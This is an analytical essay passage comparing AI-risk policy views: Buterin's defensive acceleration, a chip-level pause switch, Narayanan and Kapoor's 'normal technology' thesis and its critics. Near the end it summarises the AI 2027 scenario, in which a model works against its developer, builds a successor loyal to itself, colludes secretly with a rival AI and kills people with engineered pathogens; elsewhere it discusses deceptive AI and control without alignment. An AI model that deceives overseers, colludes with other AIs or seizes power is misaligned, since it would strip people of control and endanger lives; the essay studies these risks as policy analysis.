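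None of this addresses how people would live alongside a superintelligence. Buterin's tentative answer is for people to build AI as a tool, connect it ever more closely to their brains, and eventually merge with it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compared this to building an airplane around a bird, which would only slow the airplane down. Buterin replied that people already build AI out of human writing, so human minds may have more to contribute to intelligence than birds do to aviation. He conceded that competition might still eliminate the human part.

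### A risk of about 10%

When the 2023 essay appeared, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at around 10%. This isn't strictly an estimate of takeover, though takeover is the route to extinction he describes. By the time of the interview he had lowered it to 8 or 9%. His main reason was that AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, but later developments have weakened that reason.

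Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, called it "almost a maximally inconvenient probability". At one in a thousand, the benefits of speed would easily outweigh the risk, and at one in two, carrying on as before would be crazy. Buterin compared the probabilities in between to COVID, which caused so much political conflict because it was too serious to ignore but not deadly enough for everyone to agree on closing everything down.

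The harm from delay can't fully explain why Buterin doesn't demand a halt, since the comparison of expected deaths that counted against Andreessen at a 1% risk is ten times as strong at 10%. Buterin also fears the power needed to enforce a halt. He told Wiblin that effective global machinery for stopping AI would attract people who wanted to stop other things, such as genetic enhancement of human intelligence. A halt that reduced the risk of extinction by five percentage points but made permanent tyranny five points more likely would not be an obvious improvement.

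Buterin did not rule out halting advanced AI research. In 2023 he ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather let a single organization monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. In every poll, most respondents chose delay. He wondered whether banning the most advanced research and requiring everything below the limit to be open source might be more popular than licensing a few companies. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their opposition to a monopoly is not very surprising.

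### When there is no time to build defenses

In response to the 2023 essay, AI safety researchers argued that defenses would take too long. If AI matched people within three years and far surpassed them after another three, there would be no time to install filters in every building or repair the world's software. In the interview, Buterin answered that his estimates ranged from five years to 500, so it made sense to prepare for all of them. He added that even people who campaign for delay have to explain what the extra time would be used for. This is a decent reason to work on defenses, but they would still come too late if the five-year estimate is right.

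In *d/acc* he called this the most compelling objection he had heard and asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away. He started with California's SB 1047. He had disagreed with people who called the bill a threat to open source, since its cost thresholds excluded nearly all open models, but he criticized legislators for fitting it too closely to the AI of the time. DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's cost threshold, and developers were starting to use more of their computing power to run models than to train them. He also thought that militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

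Buterin would begin with liability, which lets people sue over harm without the law having to predict which technology will cause it. He would first hold users responsible, because they decide what an AI does. A user who may have to pay for the damage will prefer an AI that checks back often over one that acts alone for weeks. But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous, so he would also consider liability for deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, and for developers. Those who keep control of what they build would have to use some of that control, perhaps 20%, for the public's purposes, while someone who gives up control by publishing a model would escape this duty.

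His most unusual proposal is to hold owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment. If an AI broke into a hospital's servers and used them to attack a power grid, the hospital would be liable for some of the damage, so it would have a strong reason to fix its software beforehand. Nearly everyone who owns a computer or a laboratory would have the same incentive, but the rule would be hard on a small clinic that is itself a victim and can't judge its own security. Insurers could help by requiring basic precautions for coverage.

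Liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue. Buterin also concedes that liability does little to restrain militaries.

### A pause built into the chips

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would add a way to switch off most of the world's AI hardware, cutting the available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency, and that the cut could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI.

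Manufacturers would put a small secure chip into all industrial-scale AI hardware. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, would each issue a digital signature, a code that only that body can produce but anyone can check. The chip would let the hardware run for another week only if it verified all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop the hardware at the end of the week by withholding its signature.

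The bodies could authorize only all of the hardware or none of it, because the signatures would not name particular devices. They could not switch off a company's data center and leave an army's running, whereas a law ordering a shutdown can exempt the army. The secure chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record kept jointly by many computers, so that the bodies could not secretly give them to a friend. Laptops and phones would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of fetching a signature every week to discourage extending the scheme to them.

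This partly answers his own fear of global machinery for stopping technology. A switch that turns everything off is a poor tool for suppressing one company or one line of research, but it is still a powerful threat. A government that gained influence over just one of the three bodies could demand concessions from the whole world in return for next week's signature.

The switch would take years to become effective. Hardware already in use has no lock, and the switch can cut computing power by 90% only if at least 90% of that power is in locked devices. Suppose manufacturers lock all new industrial hardware, the world's total computing power doubles each year, and nobody retires old machines. The unlocked share then falls to half after one year, a quarter after two and about 6% after four, so a 90% cut becomes possible in the fourth year and a 99% cut in the seventh. That is uncomfortably slow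 if superintelligence is five years away. Faster growth in computing power or a program to retire or modify old hardware would shorten the wait. Consumer devices would lengthen it because they would stay unlocked.

The scheme would also need random inspections, locks that a determined government couldn't remove, and the participation of every major chipmaker, including those in China. Buterin mentions registering AI hardware and verifying its location as simpler ways to prepare for a pause. Any of these would require much of the international agreement that MIRI's treaty needs, although countries might accept a switch more readily because they could keep developing AI until somebody used the switch. Buterin wants the limits to apply equally to everyone. He rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then essentially force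 limits on China.

Buterin calls both liability and the switch temporary stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. Training may take longer to reach a laptop. At the rates of progress that MIRI cites for algorithms and Belrose cites for chips, a training run becomes about a thousand times cheaper in five years (3⁵ × 2² = 972). A run that costs $100 million today would then cost around $100,000, which is more than a laptop costs but an amount many people could afford. A switch on industrial hardware would no longer stop all of them, so defenses would have to be ready by then. Buterin thinks an AI trying to take over would probably hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and three of his four domains of defense correspond to these threats.

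### Tools that serve both sides

It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. As Nielsen points out, many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and someone can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear but thinks the distinction is still useful, just as freedom is a useful concept despite its unclear cases.

Programs that find security flaws are a good test of defensive acceleration, because attackers and defenders want the same ones. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had a perfect flaw finder, defenders would win, because they could use it before releasing their code. That is plausible for new software, but a flaw finder is less help to a hospital running an old program whose maker no longer exists. Whether the tool helps defenders more than attackers depends on who can install repairs.

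The label is also easy to abuse. Buterin said that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change their behavior by perhaps 10% and otherwise redescribe what they were already doing as part of his vision. An AI company could call its next model defensive in the same way.

### Who pays for defense

Defensive technology tends to lack paying customers because it also protects people who don't pay for it. A filter that stops an outbreak protects far more people than its buyer, so companies sell fewer filters than society needs. Nielsen notes that the makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks how the market would have to change, and the 2023 essay doesn't specify this. Liability for hijacked equipment is a partial answer, because it would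 give hospitals and companies a reason to buy protection.

Buterin's other answer is to find better ways to fund public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to charge for. In quadratic funding, which he helped develop, a central pool tops up small donations. The basic formula gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that receives $1 from each of 100 people gets $10,000, while a project that receives $100 from one person gets only that $100. The formula favors broad support, but one person can exploit it by posing as many donors. Buterin designed a version that caps how much each pair of accounts can draw from the pool, so an attacker with *k* accounts can take at most an amount proportional to *k*².

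Quadratic funding can still become a popularity contest, which is bad for obscure but essential software. *d/acc* describes his newer proposal, deep funding, which asks human jurors narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. People are better at answering these questions than at judging a project's total worth. In a well-known study, respondents offered about $80 to save birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000 of them. The jurors answer only a small random sample of the questions. Competing AI models answer the rest, and the system gives the most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

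These methods could divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide it. Buterin's own effort began with a windfall during a 2021 bubble, when people sent him large amounts of a dog-themed cryptocurrency. He gave much of it to an Indian COVID relief group, which sold it for about $470 million. Part of the proceeds went to Balvi, which funds open-source defenses against airborne disease. He estimated in the interview that many useful measures against pandemics would cost governments at most $5 billion, and they weren't happening. At that price, the main obstacle is probably a lack of political attention, which better ways of dividing money wouldn't fix.

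### One weak domain

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised what may be the hardest problem for d/acc: AI will speed up research of every kind, and if even one line of research gives attackers a lasting advantage, that alone could cause extinction. When Wiblin put this to Buterin in the interview, Buterin replied that domains where defense is strong can compensate for those where it is weak. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he doesn't think it's clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

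Whether he is right depends on how an attack works. Suppose cyber defenses stop 99% of attacks and biological defenses stop 50%. If an AI has to hack a laboratory before it can make a pathogen, it must beat both, and its chance of success is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If it can order the materials openly, it faces only the biological defenses and succeeds half the time. Better cyber defense helps only against attacks that require hacking. The history of warfare isn't very comforting either, since countries have avoided nuclear war mostly by threatening retaliation, which may not deter an AI or a terrorist who doesn't mind dying.

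Nielsen worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. But if some do, he thinks the only workable protection is probably for nobody to learn them, and faster research makes that harder. Buterin told Wiblin that he was open to slowing down specific fields if that seemed necessary. That makes d/acc more flexible than its name suggests, but someone would have to decide which fields to slow and enforce the decision.

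### The standard in testable form

Buterin's essays imply a test for adequate policy, though he doesn't state a precise one. In each domain where an attack could be catastrophic, working defenses must reach most of the people who need them before the means of attack become widely available. Those people must be able to use and check the defenses without permission from any one company or government. Useful technology must also keep advancing. If the defenses won't be ready in time, there must be a way to delay the danger without leaving anyone permanently in control.

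In the hospital case, where the adaptation buffer was eight months, policy passes this test if nearly all hospitals install the repair within six months and fails if they take two years, however good the repair is. Buterin's 2023 essay contains a target for pandemics that is easy to check. Within a month of an outbreak, people around the world should have a vaccine or other protection that they can make locally and give to themselves. The first COVID vaccines took about a year, which was much faster than most people had expected.

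## April 2025: AI as a normal technology

Buterin thought people might have as little as five years to prepare their defenses. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want defenses that don't depend on a central authority, but they expect society to have much longer to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, two weeks after the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly build AI far more capable than people. The timing was a coincidence, but people have read the two as rivals ever since.

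Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. Their claim is partly a forecast and partly advice about how to treat AI. The forecast is their median expectation, and it covers AI far more advanced than today's, but they don't try to predict what comes after that. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for computers.

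### Why large effects should take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organizations, laws and habits adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example from programming, where the language model is the invention and a code editor that runs on it is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually mean software tailored to each person.

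Each stage has its own speed. When factories adopted electricity, their owners had to rebuild them, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment, and a better dynamo wouldn't have saved it much time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to check in advance how a more complex model will behave. Safety also slows development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, as better software allows more driving, which produces better data, but their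 development took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real streets.

Figures for AI use can also mislead. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

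Readers often misread the essay, so the guide clarifies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly. They therefore found it strange that interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. By the same logic, a breakthrough shouldn't count against them. That is fair, but it means their view has to be judged by measures of use and harm, which arrive late, rather than by test scores.

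The AI Futures Project, whose writers include the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to patient records and train staff, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient without telling anyone. One study they cite found that 76% of doctors used it in clinical decisions. The guide cites a different survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably measured different things, which supports the guide's complaint that people can't even agree on how fast AI is spreading now.

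How fast AI companies adopt AI may also matter more than how fast most people do. These companies face few regulations and know their own models well, so they can use AI to speed up AI research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganize. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems capable enough to help remove the other obstacles, for example by influencing the bureaucracies that impose them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI and can't be removed by a better technical design. They admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself. The footnote matters more now that METR has found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's early-warning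 threshold for automating AI research.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people got most of theirs from tools and knowledge. Modern humans have much the same bodies as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence that warnings about superintelligence often use to rank species, with future machines far above people. They see AI as one more tool, whose abilities add to people's own as long as people control it.

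In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, people would lose control of AI in two steps. Growing capability would first give AI systems more power, and the systems would then use that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent this from giving AI systems more power.

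A hospital that uses an AI to order drugs can cap what the AI spends, give it only the records it needs, and have a simpler program halt abnormal orders, even if the AI might do the job better than any pharmacist. Staff can also review a sample of the orders and keep the right to cancel them. Engineers have used similar methods for years in cybersecurity and other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in making a person approve every action, because that person tends to approve actions without checking them or slow the system down so much that a less careful competitor wins. They predict that controlling AI will become a growing share of human work. They expect market forces to drive most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

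This is much easier if AI never gets far ahead of people who have AI helping them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will do so in relatively few real-world tasks, mainly ones where speed is decisive, as in chess. In many other areas, they think people are already near the limit of possible performance and the remaining error is mostly chance. They make two testable predictions, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By December 2026 the first prediction looked shaky, since the forecasting site Metaculus had reported a statistical tie between a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professionals.

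*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the comparison is set up to favor people, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person who uses it. For years after a computer beat the world chess champion, people argued that a human and a computer together could beat the computer alone. By around 2013, the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed. The reply counters with the example of predicting protein structures, where speed wasn't the obstacle. By its figures, human accuracy had stalled at about 40%, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

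Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AlphaFold gave biologists more power and took none away. That is true, but AlphaFold doesn't run a laboratory. Once people no longer improve an AI's decisions, a company that keeps them involved is paying only for safety, and the market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may start to discourage human control.

The AI Futures Project doubts that control can work without alignment once AI is much more capable than people. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects against every attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies secure their computers, but they also have to check that their own employees aren't working for the enemy, and the project thinks people will have to check their AIs in the same way. It still considers control valuable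 in the early stages, because it gives people time to develop something better. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard. Their confidence depends on their view that AI won't be much more capable than people with AI assistance, so showing that today's models are controllable wouldn't settle the dispute.

### Accidents and arms races

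Narayanan and Kapoor expect the companies that build and use AI to prevent most accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little incentive to do so. They think this could fail in a few ways, such as one company becoming so large that its mistakes hurt everyone. An AI agent that ran nearly every consumer device, for example, could destroy an enormous amount of data, and the company's later bankruptcy would not undo the damage. This is one reason they want to avoid concentrated power.

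Competition could also push companies to neglect safety, as it once did in meatpacking, mining and aviation. Companies in those industries could leave workers or customers to bear the consequences, until regulators largely stopped this by making the companies bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness has been bad for business in self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the large companies, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after regulators revoked its license. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

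"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that the market did less to discourage carelessness in social media than in the car industry. When a car crashes, people quickly blame the maker, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so social media companies could compete for attention while facing few consequences for the damage. The market therefore punishes carelessness only when people can trace the harm, and for many uses of AI this will depend on whether anyone has to report it.

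Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for competing countries to tolerate AI accidents, because accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe nuclear power plants. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of this analysis. That omission matters a good deal, because a government may hesitate to restrain civilian AI companies at all if its military depends on them. The AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department buys AI from the same companies that serve civilians, and signed $800 million in contracts with four of them in 2025.

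### Defenses outside the model

A phishing email meant to steal an employee's password shows why Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the model to prevent misuse. The model receives one ordinary request at a time, and only the attacker's program contains the whole plan.

The developer could train the model to refuse to write persuasive emails, but that would mostly hurt honest users. It could also give the model access to the user's files and messages so it can judge the user's intentions. This would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what it needs for its task, and it would give thieves a new way to reach private data. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses belong where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and limits on what someone can access with a stolen password. These defenses work whether a person or a machine wrote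 the email. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose safety training, which can still slow down casual criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have the most capable tools. Google has added language models to the programs it uses to test open-source software for flaws. If developers made their models useless for this work, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers would train their own models. In biology, an attacker still has to get materials, equipment and practical skill, so Narayanan and Kapoor favor screening orders and restricting dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

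The obvious objection is that while a hospital may take years to bring AI into its work, a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They say that slow diffusion was their argument about jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on the offense-defense balance and on what society does to become more resilient. As evidence, they note that free tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match and became core tools for defenders. They also admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites for a time in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

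The reply is consistent, but it makes slow diffusion look less comforting. A hospital that takes three years to adopt new software will also take three years to adopt an AI tool that repairs its systems, while an attacker has no such delay. The example of software flaws also may not apply to biology, because nobody can send every person a patch. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats engineered pathogens as the most concrete catastrophic risk partly because a person could use AI to make one without the AI acting on its own.

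### What "speculative" means

In the classic thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, including those people need to live. Narayanan and Kapoor think this ignores how organizations assign responsibility. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem, and expect progress because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for it.

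The AI Futures Project is less confident that companies will wait for a system to prove itself. In 2025, after an untested update, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, started calling itself "MechaHitler". Its developer briefly took it offline, then restored it for millions of users. The stakes are much lower when a chatbot insults people than when an AI controls a factory, but the episode gives little reason to expect companies to wait.

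Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could reveal this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected what the astronomers didn't know, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects a different kind of uncertainty. It depends on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would do little to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misalignment is like the asteroid, because research can show whether real AI systems resemble the paperclip maker.

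The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent because unknown facts could be decisive for nuclear war too, such as whether China's leader already plans to invade Taiwan. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the danger from AI is more like a war than an orbit, because it depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI and on deliberate attacks. Both criticisms seem right, and most large risks probably involve some of each kind of uncertainty. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to study.

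It is less useful for deciding what to prepare for. In early March 2020, some people thought a COVID pandemic was unlikely because it depended on several things nobody had yet shown, such as the virus spreading as well elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project argues that governments should have acted on their best guess at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI's risks. Research works well for an asteroid, because astronomers can measure its path years before it arrives. But if an AI conceals its aims, people might not get decisive evidence of them until it acts on them.

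### The refusal to estimate

The 2025 essay gives no probability of an AI catastrophe, for reasons Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a government needs to know where a probability came from. Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has caused no extinctions to count, and animal extinctions are a poor substitute. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory covers the future of AI and the people who govern it.

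That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament that began in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the experienced general forecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower, which looked like zero on the chart.

Past accuracy can't show whom to trust either, because exaggerating rare dangers barely worsens a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, and the other never goes below ε = 0.01, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Their answers differ on only a fraction ε of the questions. With a common scoring rule, the exaggerator loses an average of about ε on each of those, so the overall scores differ by about ε²,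 or 0.0001. Luck changes an average over *N* questions by roughly 1/√*N*. Detecting the difference requires 1/√*N* to be smaller than ε², which takes around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use estimates of extinction risk. If extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it justifies any sacrifice. And a government that bans open models has to explain the loss to the people who use them, which it can't do with an expert's hunch.

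Even if a government refuses to estimate a risk, its decisions imply a judgment about how likely that risk is. Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion a year and would reliably prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion in damage. On expected costs alone, a government should reject it only if the catastrophe has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so officials who reject it act as if they believed this. A reader made a related point in a comment on the 2024 essay, arguing that uncertainty also rules out confidence that restrictions are unnecessary.

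Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their risk estimates first. They also favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which makes an estimate less necessary. The burden of evidence affects what a democracy may fairly impose, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Favoring policies that help in every case is a better answer, but it doesn't cover policies that would help in one future and do harm in another. On those, Narayanan and Kapoor have to bet like everyone else, and they mostly bet that AI will be a normal technology.

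Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their demand for evidence unevenly. They think that if AI is normal, inequality, surveillance, lost jobs and declining trust matter more than extinction. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI erodes trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that supporting newspapers restricts nobody's freedom. That is true, but some rules against harmful uses of AI do restrict people's freedom.

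### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that people with different values could accept, since they expect the disagreement to last, and that would do little harm if their own assumptions are wrong. One of their main goals is to reduce uncertainty. They are struck by how little anyone knows about how criminals use AI, and they want governments to fund research into it and, where necessary, require companies to disclose failures. They would also judge every other policy partly by the evidence it produces. For example, open-weight models let more people study the risks, but a company that keeps its model private can more easily see what its users do.

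Narayanan and Kapoor's general approach to catastrophe is resilience, and they sort the measures for it into four groups. The broadest protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets, against many shocks, including those from AI. The second gives governments and researchers the means to act, through research funding, technical experts in government, international cooperation, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. The third includes more direct precautions, such as early warning systems, mandatory incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They think these three groups would help whatever AI turns out to be.

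The remaining policies are a gamble. They include open model releases and other ways to promote competition, wide access to AI for defense, and several regulators instead of one in charge of everything. These measures spread power and avoid dependence on a single company or agency, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the same measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue them cautiously for now, and to become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently.

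That advice works better for measures that can be reversed. A legislature that kept regulators separate can merge them later, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Caution with open-weight models should therefore mean more testing before release, since changing course afterwards achieves much less.

The AI Futures Project supports many of the other measures and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise on the rest is unlikely to work, because policies that might contain a superintelligence tend to concentrate power. The AI Futures Project sees less conflict, because it thinks rules for large companies and treaties between countries would reduce both concentration of power and the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

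### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation will fail because many organizations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. To keep a given capability scarce, a government would have to monitor more computers each year, while criminals ignored any licensing rules. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, and see no similar physical bottleneck for AI. MIRI would disagree, since its draft treaty depends on finding and limiting large collections of chips.

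Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would cause harm where it worked. Fewer companies would compete, more services would depend on the same model, and fewer researchers would have the deep access they need to study safety. People who rely on keeping a model secret may also neglect other defenses and be unprotected if somebody steals the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the criticism to safety measures inside AI companies. When a developer lets its model decide whether a user is trustworthy, the model needs more autonomy and more access to private information, which gives it some of the power they want to keep away from AI.

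The AI Futures Project finds it surprising that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would make society better at responding to shocks. A government that wants to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The two sides have different shocks in mind. It is better for hospitals to use several models in case one has a flaw, but a dangerous new ability is easier to switch off when only a few companies control it. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved a little toward the second point. They wrote in 2026 that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, although they think nonproliferation can provide a few months at most.

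### Helping AI into use

If large benefits depend on diffusion, they won't arrive automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to remove some of the obstacles, and regulation can help. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which gave people more confidence in online business. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

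Rules can also hinder useful applications of AI when they treat every use in an industry alike. An insurer might use one program to read scanned forms and another to reject claims. A law that labels all AI used in insurance "high-risk" would burden both, although only the second can seriously harm someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund things that make AI more useful but that companies have too little reason to provide, including worker training, open government data and a more reliable electricity grid. They want stronger support for people who lose their jobs, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

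Government agencies can also adopt AI too quickly or too slowly. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But if agencies wait too long, people will ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare instead, with less accountability for the answers.

### When would policy be good enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations imply a test for adequate policy, though the two don't state it precisely. Under this test, governments must learn about new harms soon after they appear, and defenses outside the models must limit those harms and allow a quick recovery. The failure of a single model or company should not bring down many services. AI must also spread to the people and organizations that could benefit from it.

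Suppose criminals start using AI to hack into hospitals. Policy passes this test if hospitals have to report the attacks, an agency recognizes the pattern within weeks, and most hospitals can keep treating patients on the day of an attack. It fails if the agency learns about the attacks from the news a year later. It also fails if hospitals stay safe only by refusing to use AI that would have helped their patients.

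Buterin judges policy by whether defenses arrive before the means of attack become common. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept some successful attacks if people recover and the defenses improve. Their standard is realistic for most crime and accidents, which no policy will prevent entirely. It doesn't help against a harm from which nobody recovers, so it depends on their judgment that such harms are unlikely or that ordinary defenses would stop them.

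In their reply to Thompson, they call the United States' record on resilience as of 2026 underwhelming, and say they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local institutions to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They suspect this is partly why restrictions look attractive.

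Readiness to change course is the hardest part of the standard to test. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they plan to turn HAL, their project for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents have crossed the thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. But they don't say which of those thresholds should lead a government to restrict AI, so officials following their advice would have to choose one themselves.

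## 2025: Could defenses hold against a superintelligent AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor trust ordinary defenses partly because they don't expect AI to get far ahead of people who have AI helping them. In July 2025 Buterin granted, for the sake of argument, that a hostile superintelligence might exist by 2030, but argued that people could still make it hard for such an AI to kill them all.

He was answering *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project), Scott Alexander and others. In it, an American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and by September 2027 its model Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. With China only two months behind, a committee still votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs a successor that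 serves Agent-4's goals. The successor wins over officials, largely by giving them excellent advice, and gains influence over the economy and the military. In 2029 it makes a secret deal with its equally untrustworthy Chinese counterpart, and a joint system called Consensus-1 replaces them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

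In a second ending, the committee votes to slow down and people remain in control. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median forecasts were later. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

### An eighteenfold cut in transmission

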